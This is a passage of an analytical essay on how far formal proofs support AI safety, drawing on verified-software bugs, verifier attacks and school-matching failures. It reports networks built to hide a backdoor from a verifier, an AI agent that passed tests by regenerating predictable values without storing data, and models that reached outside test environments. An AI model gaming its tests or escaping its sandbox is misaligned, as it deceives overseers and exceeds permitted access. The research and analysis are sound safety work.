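Experiments with debate are encouraging but test different conditions from the proofs. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about stories they could not read. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent without help. The debaters were language models of the time, far from optimal players, and they could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine.

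*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a full safety argument would need. A developer would have to show that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate implies being mostly honest, that the AI stays honest after release, and that its users can tolerate some mistakes. The theorems help with the second step, but the other three need evidence about a particular AI system and how people use it.

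### Bugs in verified software

Researchers have repeatedly found faults in systems that came with valid proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. Over more than eight months, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read the code, simulated network and disk faults, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others.

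| Where the fault lay | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Code connecting the verified part to the computer | 0 | 8 | 3 |

Most of the bugs were in the unverified parts around the verified code. Eleven were in the connecting code, and nine of those made servers crash or hang. Verdi's programmers assumed that a request always arrives in one piece, so a request that arrived in two could crash the server. Verdi also erased the old copy of its data before saving a new one, so a crash between the two steps left no copy. A user could also make the server run several commands by hiding a line break inside one.

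One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that a tool had generated from the verified program. If a computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function building the list of missing entries ran out of memory. The function had been proved correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The fault in IronFleet's specification was that it didn't require the program to discard duplicate requests. The program did discard them, as its users would expect, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch this feature off, the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature. They added a comment to the code to say so. In Chapar, a check in an example program repeated a condition the program had already tested, so the check could never fail.

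The three faults in IronFleet's tools came closest to a failure of proof. Two could make the verifier accept an incorrect program, for instance when incompatible libraries were installed. The third stopped verification from working.

These numbers come from three prototypes, and the researchers did not look for bugs in the operating system or hardware. But they searched specifically for errors in the verified protocols and found none, although such protocols are notoriously hard to program and mature unverified systems have many such errors. Verification worked very well on the parts it covered. Ammann reports similar evidence from HACMS, an American defence programme whose verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

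Newer cases follow the same pattern. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification of its core design, but many companies write their own unverified versions of it. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* attributes bugs in these versions to assumptions that programmers make when they turn the specification into working code, and that the formal model doesn't include. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also says the same systems would have had far more bugs without a formal specification.

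AI has made faulty specifications a more pressing problem. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) divides the checks on AI-written verified code into three stages: whether the verifier accepted the proof, whether the proved statement refers to the intended specification, and whether that specification says what people meant. An AI can pass the first stage by proving nothing of interest. For the second, the paper proposes an automatic test that requires a program's stated guarantee to mention at least one definition from the specification file. A guarantee can still pass this test by mentioning a definition that is true of every number. Such a definition has the same defect as the check in Chapar that could never fail. In these cases the proof is valid but the specification is faulty.

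*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how an Anthropic engineer used Claude to formalise one of the company's software tools and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this but say it doesn't establish that the tool is now correct, because the same AI wrote the model, the specification and the proof. Their firm sells help with specifications, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the studies of IronFleet and of AI-written code support it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) is optimistic about the field but also warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified".

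Verified software also leaves most questions about AI behaviour open. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, broadly supports using AI to write verified software but argues that this is no substitute for work on AI safety. The speaker thinks a company that gave up generally capable AI for such tools would lose out to competitors that kept it.

### Rounding errors in verified neural networks

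Proofs about neural networks have failed because computers round numbers. A computer using the common 64-bit format calculates 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ as 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting before adding gives 1. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic won't detect the difference.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked ordinary trained networks. They adjusted the brightness of images until a verifier could only just certify the network's answer, then searched for permitted changes where rounding error would alter that answer. They found altered images that the network misclassified, even though the verifier had certified that none existed. The fault was in the verification, which used inexact arithmetic without accounting for rounding error.

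Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built malicious networks that combined very large and very small numbers, so that the verifier's rounding hid part of each network's behaviour. This let them add a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the network's answer, which the verifier missed. Adding tiny random changes to the network's weights defeated this attack, but the researchers expected other attacks to follow.

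Careful verifiers now allow for their own rounding errors, so their proofs about the exact mathematical network are sound. But the network also rounds when it runs on a real machine, and different machines may add the same numbers in a different order or with different precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. The proof was right about the exact network, but the step from that network to the machine running it was unverified. Someone who buys a network from a supplier they don't trust would therefore need a proof that covers the arithmetic of their own hardware.

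## The argument from matching markets to AI, premise by premise

A proof about a school match and a proof about an AI system both concern mathematical objects, and somebody has to connect those objects to real schools or real machines. Matching markets show how that connection can break, which suggests an argument about AI:

1. A guarantee reaches the world only if every link between the theorem and the outcome holds.
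2. In deployed matching markets, links have failed, sometimes unnoticed for years.
3. Matching is the easier case, because its algorithms are short and its properties are exact.
4. Provable claims about AI rely on the same links and also on a model of the world.
5. A proof of safety therefore deserves no more weight than its weakest-supported link.

Few authors have drawn this comparison. Economists have mostly applied the theory of mechanisms to AI, not the record of what happened when cities used those mechanisms. For example, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to give incentives to AI agents when the designer doesn't know their preferences or abilities. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) lists other theoretical connections, such as social choice and incomplete contracts. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026)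 forecasts that the two fields in its title will enter the practice of AI alignment by 2030.

The nearest precedent, *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015), is about auctions. It gives the first machine-checked proof that honesty is optimal in the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. It also warns that a mechanism, unlike an ordinary algorithm, succeeds only if its designers have a realistic idea of how people will behave.

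### Premise 1: every link must hold

This premise needs correcting because different guarantees depend on different links. The wrong grades in Boston's exam-school admissions made the assignment unstable but left the mechanism strategy-proof. The city's neighbourhood priority failed to achieve its purpose even though both guarantees held. A more accurate premise is that each guarantee holds only under its own conditions, and helps people only if the proved property serves their purpose. The rest of the argument works equally well with this premise.

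A broken link also doesn't always cause harm. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accepting a program that could misbehave from the misbehaviour itself. The dangerous condition may never arise, or another safeguard may catch the problem. School matching has many such harmless failures, because most misreported preference lists change nobody's place.

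Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this distinction. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report estimates only P(X | A), the risk of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is one in a thousand. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, even though catastrophe would be unlikely in that case too.

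A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious errors is probably higher.

### Premise 2: links have failed in deployed markets

The obvious objection is selection bias, since newspapers report the years when a match goes wrong and nobody keeps a list of the others. Sirguiado and Xie open their study of credibility with cases of favouritism and error in China, Washington, Boston and Gothenburg, and cite news reports for all of them.

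By a rough calculation, publicised failures could be a small share of all matches. Neilson's survey implies that about 90 countries have centralised admissions. If each ran just one match a year, there would be about 900 in a decade, and a dozen publicised failures would be little more than 1 percent of them. Among the successes, the American residency match found a stable assignment every year from at least the mid-1970s to the late 1990s. *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design* calls the standard theory "tremendously useful" in designing school-assignment systems, but also documents how people depart from it.

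But there is also a bias in the other direction, because undiscovered failures can't make the news. Boston's seat order went unnoticed for about seven years. In Huaihua, China, according to Sirguiado and Xie, an official arranged places for more than 200 ineligible children in public primary schools between 2017 and 2020. Nobody knows how many similar cases remain hidden, so the true failure rate could be above or below the 1 percent in the calculation.

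Studies that examine everyone, or choose their sample before looking for faults, avoid most of this problem. In Hungary, 11 percent of all college applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver, and that figure doesn't depend on which cases drew press coverage. Ord and his co-authors cite audits from the 1990s that found errors in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real-world use, which makes the mixed-up interview marks in British medical recruitment seem less unusual.

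The premise therefore holds as a claim about what can happen. The record shows that links fail in several distinct ways and that some failures last for years. It doesn't give a failure rate for matching markets, let alone one that applies to AI.

### Premise 3: matching is the easier case

Deferred acceptance takes a few lines to describe, and anyone with the full data can test an assignment for blocking pairs. Few goals for an AI system are that exact. But some software is simpler than deferred acceptance, and families are harder to predict than most programs.

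Krentsel and his co-authors describe one problem where the specification and the world model can both be complete, a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers. There are only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and the circuit must output the correct sum, starting again from 0 after 255. Even here, the proof covers only the arithmetic, and covering heat or power consumption would need further requirements and a larger model.

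A school match is a harder case than the adder but a much easier one than an AI agent that manages a company's computers. Some provable AI claims concern easy cases, such as a proof that a decompression library never writes outside its memory. That proof has a clear requirement and needs only a model of the machine. For such components, matching is arguably the harder case, so the premise is false.

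#### Families and software

A defender of provable safety can also object that software follows instructions, while families often don't. Barthe and his colleagues quote a study of parents in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told families to rank schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it. They followed strategies based on mistaken ideas of how the match worked. The objection holds for conventional software, which can't distrust its instructions.

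It is much weaker for AI agents. Krentsel and his co-authors describe an agent that had to speed up a data store. It made the store about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but the new version no longer stored the values it received. The test values were predictable, so the program generated them again when they were requested. A proof that the program met its requirements would have been valid but useless, because the requirements didn't say that the store had to keep the values it was given. A parent who misunderstands a school match usually gains nothing by it, but this agent got a better score by finding that omission.

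#### School offices and AI laboratories

School offices are often short of money and technical staff, so their mistakes may be a poor guide to how careful a leading AI company would be. Boston and Gothenburg, for example, missed errors that a simple automatic comparison would have caught.

Rich organisations make mistakes too, though. Stock exchanges are matching markets with ample money and a regulator. *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022) mentions a heavy penalty that the US Securities and Exchange Commission imposed on the New York Stock Exchange, and *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) cites a $14 million penalty on the same exchange for multiple violations.

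AI companies have had basic operational failures of their own. Krentsel and his co-authors report that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its Claude models had reached real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the test environment. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In July 2026 an OpenAI model also escaped from a test environment its operators had assumed was isolated.

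Three runs in 141,006 is a low rate, and few school offices could search their records so thoroughly. Money and expertise evidently make better checking possible. But the faulty assumption was a simple mistake, much like recording the wrong number of seats, and proving a more advanced theorem about the model would not have corrected it.

### Premise 4: the same links and a model of the world

The links in a matching market have close counterparts in AI.

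| Link | In a school match | In a provable AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The city runs the proved algorithm | The machine runs the verified program |
| Inputs | Priorities and seat numbers are correct | Sensor readings and settings are correct |
| Behaviour | Families rank schools honestly | AI components act as the theorem assumes |
| Purpose | The rules serve the city's policy | The specification covers the harms people care about |
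| Model of the world | Hardly needed | The model includes everything that affects safety |

A school match needs only a minimal world model because the city that runs the match also assigns the seats. But a claim that an AI system's advice will injure nobody is a prediction about patients, roads or power stations, which the AI company doesn't control.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but says they "remain challenging to construct". A more detailed model helps, but no proof within the model can show that the model includes everything important. As Krentsel and his co-authors point out, any formal description of the real world is another model.

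The premise holds for claims about what an AI system will do in the world, but not always for narrower ones. According to the Singapore document, a guarantee can be limited to some modules of a system, and a proof about one sealed module may need only a model of its processor and operating system.

#### What machine checking closes

A machine-checked proof makes it almost certain that a program meets its written requirements. Most cities never had this assurance for their matching programs, so AI developers who use such proofs have an advantage in this respect. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that formal verification can't eliminate all risks but can secure a large share of vulnerable components.

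However, machine checking would have caught few of the known failures in matching markets. It would have exposed the bug in Erdil and Ergin's code, but not the wrong grades, rankings and interview marks, or the gap in Boston's neighbourhood policy.

This comparison also includes only the errors that people discovered. Parents can notice a strange admission decision, but they can't inspect a city's private code, so programming errors may be more common than the known cases suggest.

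Adding reviewers doesn't replace the missing evidence either, because people or AI systems that check a program against the same incomplete requirements can all overlook the same omission. Somebody has to ask the people affected what they want, or observe how the program behaves in use.

### The conclusion: an illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company has proved that its warehouse robot never hits anyone, and an assessor estimates how likely each link is to fail. The numbers are invented.

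| Link | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| The proof is valid | 1% |
| The robot runs the verified program | 2% |
| The sensor readings and settings are correct | 4% |
| The AI components behave as assumed | 5% |
| The specification covers the relevant harms | 8% |
| The world model includes everything relevant | 10% |

The chance that at least one link fails is at most the sum of these figures, 30 percent. It may be lower, because the sum double-counts cases in which two links fail together. The chance that all the links hold is therefore at least 70 percent. It can't exceed 90 percent, because the world model alone has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the links fail independently, it is about 73 percent.

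The argument is therefore right that nobody should be more confident in the whole chain than in its weakest link. But this only sets a maximum, and 90 percent would be a poor estimate here because several smaller doubts can add up to more than the largest one.

| Improvement | Chance that all links hold |
|---|---|
| None | At least 70% |
| Make the proof certain | At least 71% |
| Also make certain that the robot runs the verified program | At least 73% |
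| Only halve the doubt about the world model | At least 75% |
| Perfect everything except the specification and world model | At least 82% |

Perfecting the proof adds one percentage point, while halving the doubt about the world model adds five. But if the company had not yet verified its software and there was a 40 percent chance of a dangerous bug, verification could easily be its best investment.

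*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the same bound to a seven-component part of a real template for arguing that an AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. To be 95 percent confident in that part's conclusion, an assessor would need about 99.3 percent confidence in each component, because seven doubts of 0.7 percent add up to about 5 percent. The full argument has many more components. The bound holds even if the components are not independent, although the paper lists independence among the bound's assumptions. Only the alternative method, multiplying the probabilities together, needs that assumption.

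The bound can also be too pessimistic to be useful. In an example with confidences of 60, 90 and 80 percent in the three main pieces of evidence, and some doubt about the reasoning that connected them, the bound fell below zero, while multiplication gave 20 percent. Both methods also give a lower result when a careful assessor splits an argument into many small steps, because each extra step adds some doubt. The figures are judgments, and they are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate next than for certifying that a system is safe.

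#### Backup arguments and limits on harm

The weakest-link rule applies to a single chain, but a company may have two separate arguments for safety. If each has a 30 percent chance of failing and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 9 percent. If both rely on the world model in the example, that chance is at least 10 percent. So a second proof built on the same model adds much less assurance than crash tests with a real robot.

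Finally, the company can reduce the harm that follows a failure. Suppose the robot hits nobody when all the links hold, and has a 1 percent chance of seriously injuring someone when any link fails. The risk of serious injury is then at most 30 percent of 1 percent, or 0.3 percent. A perfect proof lowers this limit to 0.29 percent. Slowing the robot down instead, so that a failed link is ten times less likely to cause a serious injury, lowers it to 0.03 percent.

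### Proved properties as tests

In the argument so far, a proof has served only as a source of confidence. It can also help people find faults by giving them an exact claim to test. Some of the best evidence for this comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data.

The limit depends on a number called ε. When an attacker tries to tell whether an AI model's training data included a particular record, the rate of correct detections can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, ignoring a tiny correction. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested a training program with a claimed ε of 0.21, which allows a ratio of up to about 1.23.

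They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set with one extra image. Their test detected the image in 4,922 of the models trained with it and raised a false alarm for 174 of those trained without it, a ratio of about 28. Even after a generous allowance for chance, ε had to be above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

Tramèr and his co-authors then found the cause. The program protects privacy by adding random noise, and the amount depends on how much one image can influence the result. The programmers had divided this influence by the number of images processed together, although an earlier step had already accounted for that number, so the program added far too little noise. Its developers accepted the finding and began fixing the error.

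The fault was provable because the developers had made an exact claim. The detection counts would not have contradicted a promise of only "strong privacy". Training 1,000 models, which would take one graphics processor about eight hours, would have been enough to reject the exact claim with 99 percent confidence.

A guarantee can also help to locate a fault. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) run a program twice with the same random numbers, on two datasets that differ by one person. In the second run, they replace the output of each privacy-protecting step with its output from the first. Any value computed from those outputs alone should then be the same in both runs. If one differs, private data has leaked into that part of the code. They also measure how much one person's data changes the input to each step and compare this with the limit that the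 program declares.

With these tests they found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. They write that such violations mostly come from how programmers combine the basic privacy-protecting steps, not from the steps themselves. This supports both sides, because specialists who know the theorems still write code that breaks the guarantees, but an auditor can use the theorems to work out exactly what to measure.

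#### From stock exchanges to schools

Many stock exchanges start the day with an auction that sets one price for each stock. *Double Auctions* (Garg, Raja and colleagues, 2024) contains a machine-checked proof that the main rules for these auctions determine how many shares each order trades, though not who trades with whom. Anyone with the orders can therefore run a verified program and compare its totals for each order with the exchange's.

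They did this for the 100 largest stocks on one day at a major exchange. Because they chose the stocks by size, the test avoids the selection that affects news reports. The totals agreed for 97 stocks. For each of the other three, the exchange had left an order to sell at any price unfilled. Its records also contained a change to that order, made at the exact microsecond of the auction and at exactly the auction price. Garg and his co-authors suspect that the exchange's own system made these changes under a rule they didn't know about. In that case, the program may have worked as intended, and the test exposed a gap in the published description of the rules.

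Guarantees in school matching have helped in the same way. Stability lets students recognise some wrong assignments, and strategy-proofness gave economists a reason to reuse Boston families' old preference lists when they diagnosed the neighbourhood priority. Gothenburg had no exact rule to test against.

These tests detect only violations of the proved property, and they require access to the implementation. Tramèr and his co-authors say their work would have been much harder if the developers had not published their code. But a guarantee that turns out to be false can still be worth having if the people relying on it test it before it does serious harm.

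### How reversible the errors are

Errors in school matching are often partly reversible. The French ministry could withdraw the excess offers, although some programmes had offered ten times too many places. Repairs get harder as people act on the result. Gale and colleagues give the example of public housing, where an authority could not fairly evict a family that had already moved into a flat assigned by mistake.

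Some AI errors are easier to reverse than these, because a company can replace a faulty program overnight without taking anyone's seat. Krentsel and his co-authors recommend testing a new program on copies of real requests, releasing it to a small group first, and keeping a tested way to restore the old version. They also want more realistic tests and more human attention for changes that would be hard to undo. Automatic deployment works against these precautions, because one wrongly accepted change can reach many users before anybody notices it.

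Other errors can't be undone. If a faulty screening program lets a DNA synthesiser make a dangerous virus, correcting the program will not remove the virus. A small doubt about the proof matters far more in such cases. Ord and his co-authors note that an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, while the same extra chance of a house fire does not.

This difference also limits what AI developers can copy from matching markets. Cities and exchanges have improved their systems largely by finding faults after people started using them. A developer whose system could cause irreversible harm has to find its faults before release, without reports from the public.
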